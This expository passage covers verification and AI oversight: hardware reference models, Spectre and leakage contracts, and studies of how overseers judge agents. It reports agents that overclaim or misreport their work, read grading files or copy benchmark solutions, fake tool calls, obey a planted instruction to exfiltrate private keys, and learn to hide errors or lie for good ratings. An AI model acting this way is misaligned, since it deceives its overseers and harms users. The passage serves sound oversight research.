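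A pass also means little if the checker cannot report a failure. The engineers therefore keep a permanent test for each checker. They plant a fault, such as by flipping one bit of a stored value, suppressing a store, or altering one instruction's result, and the checker must report it. They once nearly accepted a set of these tests that had passed only because the setting that plants the faults was missing. They now confirm that the software planted the fault before they look at the verdict. Catching a planted fault shows that a checker can detect that kind of error, but not how many other kinds it would miss.

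Engineers can also dismiss a real error as a false alarm. A built-in check in Vortex fired at startup, and the team suppressed it for months so that the simulation could run. When they restored it and looked for the cause, they found that parts of the circuit received an undefined reset signal until the first clock tick. After they fixed this, the check no longer fired.

### Why the reference is rarely independent

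SimX comes from the same project as Vortex, and NEMU comes from the same team as XiangShan. Developers who misunderstand a rule when they design the circuit may repeat the mistake when they write the reference. They may also copy the circuit's behavior into the reference on purpose, as the Vortex engineers did with odd addresses. In both cases the reference matches the circuit, but the match is not evidence that the circuit is correct.

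An outside reference helps only with the parts it can model. In the Vortex study, engineers cross-checked SimX and Vortex against the RISC-V simulator Spike, and all three agreed on all 11,076 results compared. But Spike can't run Vortex's special instructions for parallel threads, so the check covers one thread of one warp and stops at the first special instruction. No independent reference exists for the parallel behavior that distinguishes a graphics processor from an ordinary processor.

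Independence doesn't help if the error is in an input that both models receive. In one case, the engineers compiled a test program for a different hardware configuration from the one under test. Vortex and SimX ran the faulty program in the same way, so every check passed although the test verified nothing. The engineers added a direct check of the configuration but regard errors in other shared inputs as an open problem.

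The risk grows when one AI agent writes the circuit, the reference model and the testbench, as in *BEHAVE*. The agent works from a written specification and, during development, uses its own testbench to check that the circuit and the reference agree. If it misreads the specification, it can build the same mistake into all three, and its tests will pass. The researchers therefore score the circuit and the reference separately, each against a golden model that the agent never sees.

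In their results, the circuit and the agent's reference model usually failed together. After training, the language model Qwen3.8-27B produced 45 acceptable circuits and 45 acceptable reference models on 60 tasks, and both were acceptable on 44. The reference therefore failed in 14 of the 15 cases where the circuit failed. If the failures had been independent, both would have failed on about four tasks. The two need not contain the same mistake, since an agent can get each wrong in a different way on a hard task, and an agent that submits nothing fails on both. Still, in only one of the 15 circuit failures did the agent have a correct reference that could have exposed the error.

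A second agent's version may not solve this, because two versions can share a misunderstanding. In building and adapting its 921 tasks, *BEHAVE* had one agent write a reference model and another write a second model without seeing the first. Comparing the two led to revisions in 6 tasks, and a review by another agent led to revisions in 14. Human reviewers with AI assistance then requested changes to 30 more versions that had passed these checks. Most of the changes concerned unclear specifications or interfaces, but 7 concerned models or circuits that did not do what the specification required.

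### How a correct implementation can leak a secret

Each fault described so far would show up in a single run if the reference and the observation function were good enough. Some properties depend on how several runs relate, and an implementation can lose them even when every run is correct.

Suppose a device holds a secret bit, and its specification always allows it to output either 0 or 1. An implementation outputs the secret bit.

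| Secret bit | Outputs the specification allows | Output of the implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The specification allows every run of this implementation, so the implementation is correct in Abadi and Lamport's sense, and a refinement mapping can prove it. Yet anyone who sees the output learns the secret. Under the specification, an output of 1 reveals nothing because it is possible with either secret. The implementation removes one of the two possible outputs in each row, which refinement permits, but the secret was safe only while both remained possible.

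Checking each run separately can't reveal the leak, since an output of 1 is always allowed. To find it, an engineer has to compare the device's possible outputs when the secret is 0 with those when the secret is 1. The secret is safe only if the two sets of outputs are the same.

Hardware references leave timing unspecified in much the same way. An untimed reference allows a circuit to take any number of clock cycles, including a number that depends on a secret. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a processor that takes 1 cycle to divide by 0 or 1 and 32 cycles to divide by anything else. Its results are always correct, but someone who can time the division can tell a divisor of 0 or 1 from any other.

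### Spectre

The best-known leak of this kind affected processors from Intel and AMD and others based on ARM designs. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, exploited speculative execution, in which a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. Consider a program that checks whether a position x lies inside an array. If it does, the program reads the byte at x and uses it to choose a location in a second array. An attack works as follows:

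1. The attacker runs this code repeatedly with valid positions, so the processor learns to expect them.
2. The attacker supplies a position outside the array. The processor has to fetch the array's size from slow memory before it can complete the check.
3. While it waits, the processor guesses that the position is valid. It reads a secret byte from outside the array and uses it to choose a location in the second array, which it loads into the cache, a small fast memory.
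4. The check fails, and the processor restores its registers. The loaded data stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times reads from the second array. The fast one shows which location the processor loaded, and therefore what the secret byte was.

After step 4, the registers and main memory hold what the instruction set requires. Comparing them with an instruction-set simulator would reveal no error, because the simulator has no cache and no clock. Kocher and colleagues note that people had assumed wrong guesses were harmless for security because processors undid their effects. The researchers used these attacks to read the entire memory of a victim program, and to read a browser's memory from JavaScript running inside it.

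### Leakage contracts

Kocher and colleagues concluded that instruction sets should specify what a processor may reveal. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, developed a formal way to do this. A leakage contract adds to the instruction set a list of what each instruction may leak. Let C(p, σ) be everything the contract allows to leak when program p starts in state σ, and let A(p, σ) be everything an attacker can observe on the real processor. The processor satisfies the contract if, for all programs p and all starting states σ and σ′:

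if C(p, σ) = C(p, σ′), then A(p, σ) = A(p, σ′)

The condition compares two runs, as the secret-bit example requires. Under it, programmers must keep secrets from affecting what the contract reveals, and hardware designers must ensure that an attacker can learn nothing more.

Reineke's processor satisfies a contract that reveals every divisor, and also a tighter one that reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. It violates a contract that reveals only the number being divided, which implies that dividing by 0 and dividing by 42 should look identical. The first takes 1 cycle and the second takes 32. A programmer who relies on the first contract can safely divide a secret number by 7, but can't safely use a secret as the divisor.

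Before Spectre, many programmers relied on an unwritten contract under which an attacker could learn which instructions a program ran and which memory addresses it used, but only along the path the program actually took. Guarnieri and colleagues show that a simple processor without speculation satisfies this contract and that modern speculative processors do not. They define a weaker contract under which an attacker can also learn the addresses used along wrongly guessed paths. Their model of a speculative processor satisfies it, but programmers then have to keep secrets from affecting those paths as well.

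According to Reineke, researchers had proved by 2026 that several small open-source processors satisfy leakage contracts. If a processor implements its instruction set correctly, engineers can check for leaks separately, using only the processor's own runs. The proof methods do not yet scale to complex commercial processors, whose designs are usually secret. Researchers test those chips by running a program on two inputs that should look the same under the contract and checking whether an attacker could tell them apart. They have found unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors this way, but testing can't show that none remain.

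A contract also covers only the attacker its designers assumed. A proof about timing doesn't rule out leaks through power consumption, for which researchers have developed separate contracts. Some tools derive a contract from a circuit instead of checking one that engineers supply. Reineke describes a tool that produces precise contracts and proves that they cover every leak visible to the chosen attacker, but people still have to propose the kinds of information that each instruction might reveal.

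## What does an overseer lose by judging an agent from a summary?

An overseer watching an agent has to decide what to do next, such as letting the agent continue, handing the task to a stronger system or stopping the agent. Overseers often base this decision on a summary, such as a risk score, a progress report or a shortened log. Leaving out detail does no harm if the overseer would have made the same decision with it, so the harm a summary does depends on which decisions it changes.

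### Sufficient summaries and abstraction loss

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea. Let h be everything the agent has done so far, and let g(h) be the summary the overseer sees. For each available action a, Q_a(h) is the expected payoff of taking it now, with costs included. The summary g is *sufficient* if some rule that uses only g(h) always picks an action with the highest Q_a(h). A sufficient summary can leave out nearly everything about the agent's run, as long as it never gives the same summary for situations that call for different actions.

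The *abstraction loss* is the cost of a summary that is not sufficient:

Gap(g) = V* − V_g

V* = E[max_a Q_a(h)]

V_g = E[max_a E[Q_a(h) | g(h)]]

V* is the average payoff for an overseer who knows h and always takes the best action. V_g is the average payoff for an overseer who sees only g(h) and so must choose one action for all the situations that share a summary. This overseer's best choice is the action with the highest average payoff across those situations.

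Suppose two equally likely states have the same risk score. In state A, a stronger model could still complete the task, but in state B, no intervention can prevent failure and trying one only uses up resources.

| Action | Payoff in state A | Payoff in state B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An informed overseer intervenes in A and quits in B, for an average of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. An overseer who has only the score does best by intervening in both states, for an average of 0.3, so the abstraction loss is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

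Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss when one action is best in some situations and another is best in the others, each by a margin of at least γ. The bound is γ times the smaller group's share of the situations with a given summary value, averaged over all summary values. In the example, quitting beats intervening by 0.2 in state B, and each state makes up half of the cases, so the bound is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals the actual loss.

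Calibrating the score adds no information about which failing tasks an intervention would save. Calibration adjusts the score to match observed frequencies, so that about 70 of every 100 tasks with a score of 0.7 fail. If the agent is equally likely to fail in both states, a perfectly calibrated score is still the same for both. Recalibrating with a strictly increasing function T also leaves the order of scores unchanged. Since T(g(h)) > T(t) exactly when g(h) > t, any threshold on the new score picks out the same situations as some threshold on the old one. Calibration can still help an overseer who uses a fixed threshold or who multiplies probabilities by losses.

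A risk score is enough in two extreme cases. If help always succeeds, the overseer only needs to know how likely the agent is to fail without it. If no alternative is ever better than letting the agent continue, no summary could improve the decision. Between these extremes, help works on some failing tasks but not others, and an overseer who sees only the risk score can make worse decisions.

### The ALFWorld experiments

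Measuring the loss requires knowing what would have happened under each action, but an ordinary log covers only the action taken. Zhang and colleagues therefore used ALFWorld, a replayable text-based simulation of household tasks. They ran agents built on two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and returned each agent to a chosen point in its run. From there they tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an idealized expert, and quitting. The *regret* of a choice is the payoff of the best option minus the payoff of the chosen one.

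They then trained models to predict a single score from the run so far, and used two thresholds on the score to choose an action. The versions differed only in their training label, and all used the same 26 input features, type of predictor and method for setting the thresholds.

| What the predictor learned to estimate | Average regret over 26 runs |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail if it continued | 0.513 |
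| The payoff of continuing | 0.451 |
| The payoff of intervening minus the payoff of continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the intervention would succeed | 0.124 |
| The payoff of intervening | 0.094 |

The features contained the same information in every case, and the label determined how much of the useful part the score kept. The same change of label also cut regret from 0.295 to 0.098 on a second set of situations, taken mostly from the middle of runs.

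The difference between the two payoffs did worse than the payoff of intervening alone because the overseer can't tell from it when to quit. In state B above, intervening is 0.8 better than continuing, but quitting is better still. The difference would also be 0.8 if continuing yielded 0.1 and intervening yielded 0.9, but then the overseer should intervene. A version that used both payoffs separately, with a slightly different decision rule, had the lowest regret, at 0.069.

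High-risk situations in ALFWorld were much like states A and B. Among those with a failure score above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds were mixed all along the scale. One calibration method cut the error in a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged at 0.318. Another method raised the regret of the failure score from 0.358 to 0.462 because it gave some neighboring scores the same value, merging situations that the original score had kept apart.

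Zhang and colleagues next tested their controllers live on 300 new ALFWorld tasks. After each step, a controller could let the agent continue, hand the rest of the task to the language model GPT-5.4, or quit. The controller that relied on a failure score handed off 48% of the tasks and had a success rate of 37%. A controller trained on the outcomes of the different options handed off 35% and had a success rate of 45%. Handing off every task had a success rate of 40%.

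In this live test, the better controller differed in its input as well as its training label, because it read the features directly instead of a single score. The test also doesn't separate the benefit of better handoffs from that of quitting hopeless tasks sooner. Each success scored 1 and each failure −1, with small deductions for steps and handoffs. On that scale, the better controller averaged only 0.03 more than quitting every task at the first decision.

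The full controller's advantage over failure-score routing was smaller on the other benchmarks. It reduced regret by 0.396 on ALFWorld but by 0.076 on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. The reduction was 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.019 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The HotpotQA result was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

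On GSM8K and HotpotQA, the intervention was to have the same model check its work and answer again. To see whether this weak help explained the small gains, Zhang and colleagues replaced the second answer with the correct one. With a fixed controller, the gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, while on HotpotQA it rose only from 0.043 to 0.052. Weak help probably limited the gain on GSM8K, and on HotpotQA the failure score may already contain most of the information needed for the decision. The test is inconclusive because when help always succeeds, the probability of failure is enough to make the decision. Any remaining gain must come from better estimates of that probability, not from information the score lacked.

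Collecting outcomes both with and without intervening took about twice as much computation as running the agent to the end once. In a separate ALFWorld experiment, a quarter of the extra runs gave 92% of the full gain. The need for an environment that researchers can rewind is harder to meet, because actions such as emailing a customer can't be undone.

### Reports that agents write themselves

In the ALFWorld experiments, researchers computed the summary from a record of the run. In everyday use, the summary is often the agent's own final message, so the agent being judged controls what the summary leaves out.

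In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately such messages describe the work. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing a billing service for security problems or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each task's files fit within every model's context window. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews and gave them no reason to hide anything. A script then searched each agent's log for text from each file and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

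Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A language model then compared each agent's final message and saved report with the list of unread files. The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each task and counted how many the agents reported.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file | 366 | 32.4% |
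| Left files unread and disclosed it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

In 622 of the incomplete reviews (80.4%), the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Only 366 reviews were complete, so a report with no admitted gap came from an incomplete review at least 63% of the time. The final message was therefore not a sufficient summary, because a manager couldn't reliably use it to tell a complete review, which they might accept, from an incomplete one, which they might send back.

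Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were harder to find. But because they admitted the gap, their readers knew that someone had to look again.

The share of incomplete reviews with an undisclosed gap ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled the reader in different ways. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, but it did not mention the gap in another 54. A checker that looked only for false statements would have judged it one of the most honest models in the study.

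In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation to sub-agents for six models. With delegation, agents read every file more often, but they were no better at disclosing incomplete reviews. In 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, they did not disclose this. Delegation adds another layer of summary, because the main agent writes its report partly from what its sub-agents tell it. In the Claude Opus 5 documentation that Smyth and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on its sub-agents' claims without verifying them.

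The rates describe demanding reviews, not agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks by trying them on Claude Opus and found that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, but they did not test this.

Newer models can also leave out what went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described two alignment tests in which the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. A user who reaches the same models through other software may not get those instructions.

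### Unfaithful reports in everyday programming

Benchmarks may exaggerate the problem if their tasks are unusually tedious. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead examined real conversations between developers and coding agents. The study took 435 work reports from randomly chosen sessions and compared each claim with the earlier conversation and tool records. A claim was unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

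Yang and colleagues examined 339 other claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The rest mostly misreported an observation, credited work to the wrong object or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. Because users caught all of these errors, the sample may underrepresent errors that are hard to notice.

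Agents made many of the false claims after doing real work and running real checks. In one case, an agent merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository, so the developer's proposed change still lacked them. In another, an agent reported that a fix was live and "healthy" after a successful health check, but the check had examined the previous version. In both cases the evidence was accurate but concerned something other than what the agent claimed, like the false matches that a wrong map produces in hardware.

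A third agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would use it. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it with the real program, it hung. The stand-in had left out the services that the result depended on.

Such errors take time to sort out. After a user's first challenge, the average case involved 4.3 user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, although the median was 5.6 minutes. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and testing between messages.

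Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which has the language model GPT-6 Astra identify the claims in a report and check them against the agent's earlier records, guided by the four kinds of error. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. Given the same records but only a brief request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 59.7%, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct. The more specific instructions therefore helped a great deal. The judge in Im's study likewise caught more forbidden changes once it had the policy document. FaithDetector's results may be somewhat inflated, because Yang's team defined the errors, labeled the reports and built the tool.

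### Recording effects outside the agent

An overseer can check a report against the agent's log only if the log contains the relevant events. This log, which researchers call a trajectory, lists the agent's actions, what its tools returned, and its written reasoning where the provider makes that available.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to find fabricated references in a bibliography. An attacker has added a line to the agent's guidance files that tells it to run a script before reporting. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server, then performs the check the user expects. The trajectory contains a single command that finished without an error.

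AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the network traffic and system calls of the agent and every program it starts. System calls are the requests programs make to the operating system when they open a file, start another program or contact a server. In the bibliography example, the recording shows a program opening a private key and then connecting to the attacker's server.

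This record also doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself, which matters because some agents have tampered with their logs. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Bühler and colleagues used AgentSpy to look for behavior that ordinary tests miss. They examined 88 task-model pairs in which all three runs had passed every test. In 16 of them (18.2%), two of the researchers found activity unrelated to the task, most often contact with an online service that the task did not require. In six, the agent had read the files that graded its work, and in two it had run the benchmark's own solution. All the cases of these last two kinds involved the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

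The experiment also tested fixed security rules, such as one that raises an alarm when a program opens a private key. The rules detected 14 of the 18 runs in which the agent carried out a hidden malicious instruction, and they raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs. The experiment used only one example of each of five types of attack, so it shows little about how well the rules would detect other attacks.

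All four misses involved the same attack. A script added a hostile address to the project's settings for Git, a tool that stores and shares versions of code. The agent had permission to change files in the folder containing those settings, and the script contacted no server, so no rule applied. The attack would cause harm only if someone later uploaded code to the hostile address. A rule against new addresses would catch this attack, but it would raise false alarms on tasks that require adding one.

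System calls also leave out most of the data a program reads from or writes to a file after opening it. In the customer-record migration, AgentSpy could show that the agent's program had reached the new database, but not that it had written forty blank rows. System calls don't show what reached the model either. If a search command opens every file in a project but returns only three matching lines, an overseer looking at the system calls might conclude that the agent had reviewed the whole project. The trajectory would show that only those three lines had reached the model, so an overseer checking a claim of a full review would need it, even though it is less trustworthy than the system calls.

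### Summarizing actions to find unexpected behavior

More detailed records create more material to review, and a rule or a language-model judge helps only if someone has thought of what to look for. For example, *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes agents on a coding benchmark that found the official solution by running a command that lists a project's earlier versions. When the researchers showed this command to Claude Opus 4.6, it called it a routine step. The model identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

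Their tool, also called Hodoscope, directs human reviewers to actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others. The groups might be different models on the same benchmark, or one model on different tasks. The tool works in four steps:

1. A language model summarizes each action in two lines of about ten words each, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. The summary omits file names, project names and the content of any output.
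2. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers.
3. The tool uses these numbers to place each action on a two-dimensional map.
4. It highlights the areas where one group's actions are denser than the average of the other groups, and a person inspects some of the original actions there.

With this method, Zhong and colleagues found a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from a project and asks an agent to rewrite it. The project's history still contained the original code, and some agents copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the scores of five models fell. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell the most, from 50.0% to 18.8%.

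The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to inspect before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating.

| Review order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, while in SWE-bench, agents fix real software problems. On SWE-bench, the method did no better than random order when it used the full text of each action. Project names and technical vocabulary probably made actions from the same project cluster together, which obscured what the agents were doing. Summaries helped here because they removed this irrelevant detail.

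The same detail can be essential for another question. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong repository would probably get the same two-line summary as one that uploaded it to the right one, because the summary leaves out the repository's name. A reviewer could see the name by opening the original action, but would have no reason to choose that action over thousands of similar ones. The reason stated in the summary is also a guess by a language model, and the model could describe a harmful action as routine.

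Hodoscope also needs a suitable comparison group, because it works less well when every group misbehaves equally often. A single bad run may not form a visible cluster. The three tests measured how quickly a reviewer finds a problem that does form one, but not how many other kinds of problem stay hidden.

Once reviewers have found a new kind of misbehavior, they can tell an automated judge to look for it, but this can make the judge worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of four language-model judges. Two weaker judges became better at telling cheating runs from honest ones. A stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, caught 86% of cheating runs at a false-alarm rate of 5% without the examples, but only 58% with them. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus less on other forms of cheating.

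### Summarized histories for action checkers

Some overseers have to judge an action before the agent takes it, so they need to know what the agent has already done. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, a checker for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. After each step, a language model compares the screen before and after the action and writes a short description of what changed. When the agent proposes its next action, DeAction uses the user's request, these descriptions and the current screen to decide whether the action serves the request.

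On a sample of human-labeled actions, the checker performed best with the written descriptions, less well with the earlier screenshots and worst with a bare list of actions. A description used 41 tokens, the units of text a language model processes, while a screenshot used more than 1,000. Each check took 11 seconds with descriptions and 18 with screenshots. Ning and colleagues argue that current models struggle to interpret long sequences of screenshots.

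This may still be consistent with Sheshanarayana and Goli's finding that compacting the earlier history made some correct judgments fail. They counted only judgments that had been correct on the full record, so their count could show harm from compaction but not improvement. Ning and colleagues measured overall performance, which includes both the judgments a summary corrects and those it spoils. A summary may therefore improve a checker's average performance while causing it to miss particular faults.

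The best version of DeAction detected 76.8% of the off-task actions on the full benchmark, and 89.9% of the actions it flagged were off-task. Its errors included treating well-disguised malicious instructions as legitimate, misjudging what a click at a given position would do, and defining task relevance too narrowly. Better summaries of past steps would not necessarily fix any of these errors.

Descriptions based on screenshots can include only what was visible on screen. In the auto-reply case from *OfficePrism*, the wrong value looked just like the right one, so neither a description nor the original screenshots would have revealed the error.

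## What do agents learn when raters see only part of their work?

Developers often use overseers' judgments to train an agent. Researchers call the people who supply these judgments raters or annotators. If a rater mistakenly gives a misleading log a good rating, training makes the agent more likely to produce such logs in future.

### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters usually compare outputs instead of scoring each one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual steps. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as how harmful they are, and developers combine the rankings if more than one rater judged the same output. The developers then fit a reward model to the rankings and train the language model to score well on it.

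To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is that a rater picks run a over run b with probability

P(a over b) = σ(β(G(a) − G(b))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

G is the *return*, the total value of a run to the rater, and β measures how consistently the rater picks the better run. If β is 1, the rater picks a run that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 about 95% of the time. Conversely, a run that wins 73% of comparisons against another must be better by 1. With enough comparisons, developers can recover the return of every run, up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't change the best choice.

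### The return the rater believes in

This reasoning assumes that raters see everything the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when they see only an observation of the run, such as a log. The rater has to guess which run produced the log. Let B(s′ | o) be the probability the rater gives to run s′ after seeing observation o. The rater then judges run s by the average return of all the runs that might have produced its log:

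G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | obs(s)) · G(s′), summed over all possible runs s′

A reward model fitted to these judgments learns G_obs. An agent trained on it maximizes J_obs, its average G_obs, but the developers wanted it to maximize J, its average G. Any two runs with the same log get the same score, even if the agent acted differently in each.

The result assumes unlimited comparisons, raters who follow the choice formula, and a fixed observation for each run. Lang and colleagues consider the assumption about raters optimistic and expect real people to cause problems at least as bad. The problem would disappear if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves, including how often it leaves a blank log after a failure. J_obs would then equal J. But training keeps changing the agent, so raters would have to keep updating their knowledge.

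### An installation with hidden errors

Suppose an agent can either try to install a program or skip the installation. An attempt succeeds half the time, which is worth 1 to the user. Otherwise it fails and leaves the system in a mess, which is worth −2. Skipping is worth 0, and the log shows that the agent skipped.

A successful installation leaves a message in the log, and a failed one normally leaves an error message. If the agent has used a command that discards errors, a failed installation leaves the log blank. Many programs print nothing when they succeed, so the rater assumes a blank log means success with probability 0.8 and values it at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4.

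| What the agent does | True average return | Average return the rater believes in |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | 0 |
| Install and show errors | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | −0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 |

Skipping the installation is best, but the agent learns to install anyway and hide the errors. The log contains no false statement, and the rater's inference from a blank log would be reasonable for many programs.

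A more suspicious rater would prevent this. If the rater assigns probability q to success when the log is blank, hiding errors appears to be worth 1.5q − 0.5, which is negative when q is below one third. The rater therefore only needs to think that a blank log is at least twice as likely to mean failure as success.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how far a rater misjudges a run in each direction:

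- **Overestimation error:** E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- **Underestimation error:** E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

In the example, a hidden failure is worth −2 but raters value it at 0.4, so its overestimation error is 2.4. Half of the attempts fail, so an agent that hides errors has an average overestimation error of 1.2.

Lang and colleagues then define two kinds of bad behavior by comparing an agent with a reference agent, here one that achieves the highest possible true return. An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference's and it looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference's but its true return is lower too. Overjustification means spending too much effort proving that the work went well. They compare it to a doctoral student who fills an hour's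 meeting with a detailed account of last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their theorem applies when the agent that looks best is not truly best and the truly best agent does not look best. If a given run always produces the same observation, the agent that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

For any agent, J_obs − J equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The agent that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best agent, so its J_obs − J is larger. It therefore has either a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification.

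Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Lang and colleagues follow a philosophical definition of deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. An agent that found the error-hiding command by chance and kept using it because it earned higher scores would meet their definition. The result also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

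A second example shows both problems. An agent can install a software package quietly, so that the log records only errors, or it can print a long log that the user would rather not see. Half of the attempts succeed. A success is worth 5 with a quiet log and 4 with a long one, a failure is worth −1, and skipping the installation is worth 0. In this example, skipping leaves the same empty log as a quiet success.

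| What the agent does | True average return | To a rater who gives silence a 90% chance of meaning success | To a rater who gives it a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | **4.5** | **0.5** |
| Install quietly | **2** | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** |

Bold figures mark the best option in each column except the last, where the best is the long log, at 1.5. The agent learns to do nothing when a trusting rater takes silence as success, and to print the long log when the rater is suspicious. No level of trust makes a quiet installation the best option, because skipping always produces the same silence without the risk of a visible error. A more suspicious rater was enough in the first example, but here the rater needs different information, such as a short message after each success.

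### More convincing without being better

Lang and colleagues confirmed most of their predictions by training simulated agents on simulated ratings, but only in environments with a handful of states. Evidence from real raters is older than the theory. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only moved in front of the ball, and raters who thought it had grasped the ball rewarded it. Lang and Forré also cite 2024 work by Wen and colleagues, in which trained language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

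In more recent experiments, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *RLHS*) measured satisfaction and usefulness separately. They trained shopping chatbots based on the small models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The usefulness score was −1 if the customer bought a product that didn't meet their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one.

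A larger language model played the customer and rated each conversation before learning how the purchase turned out. As the chatbot trained on these ratings, satisfaction rose while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three televisions had it.

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people. One was trained on immediate ratings, and the other on ratings given after a simulation had shown the outcome of the purchase, a method they call hindsight simulation.

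| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so the developers could not have used immediate ratings to tell which one was better. Customers of the first chatbot would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. The human study did not include the chatbot as it was before training, so the evidence that training made it worse comes from the simulated customers.

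Hindsight works by changing what the rater bases the rating on. The simulated outcome can contain errors, but the chatbot's words don't influence them, so it gains nothing by trying to make the outcome look better. In the installation example, a rater could try to open the program before judging the log. That check helps only if it covers what went wrong, and Liang and colleagues note that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

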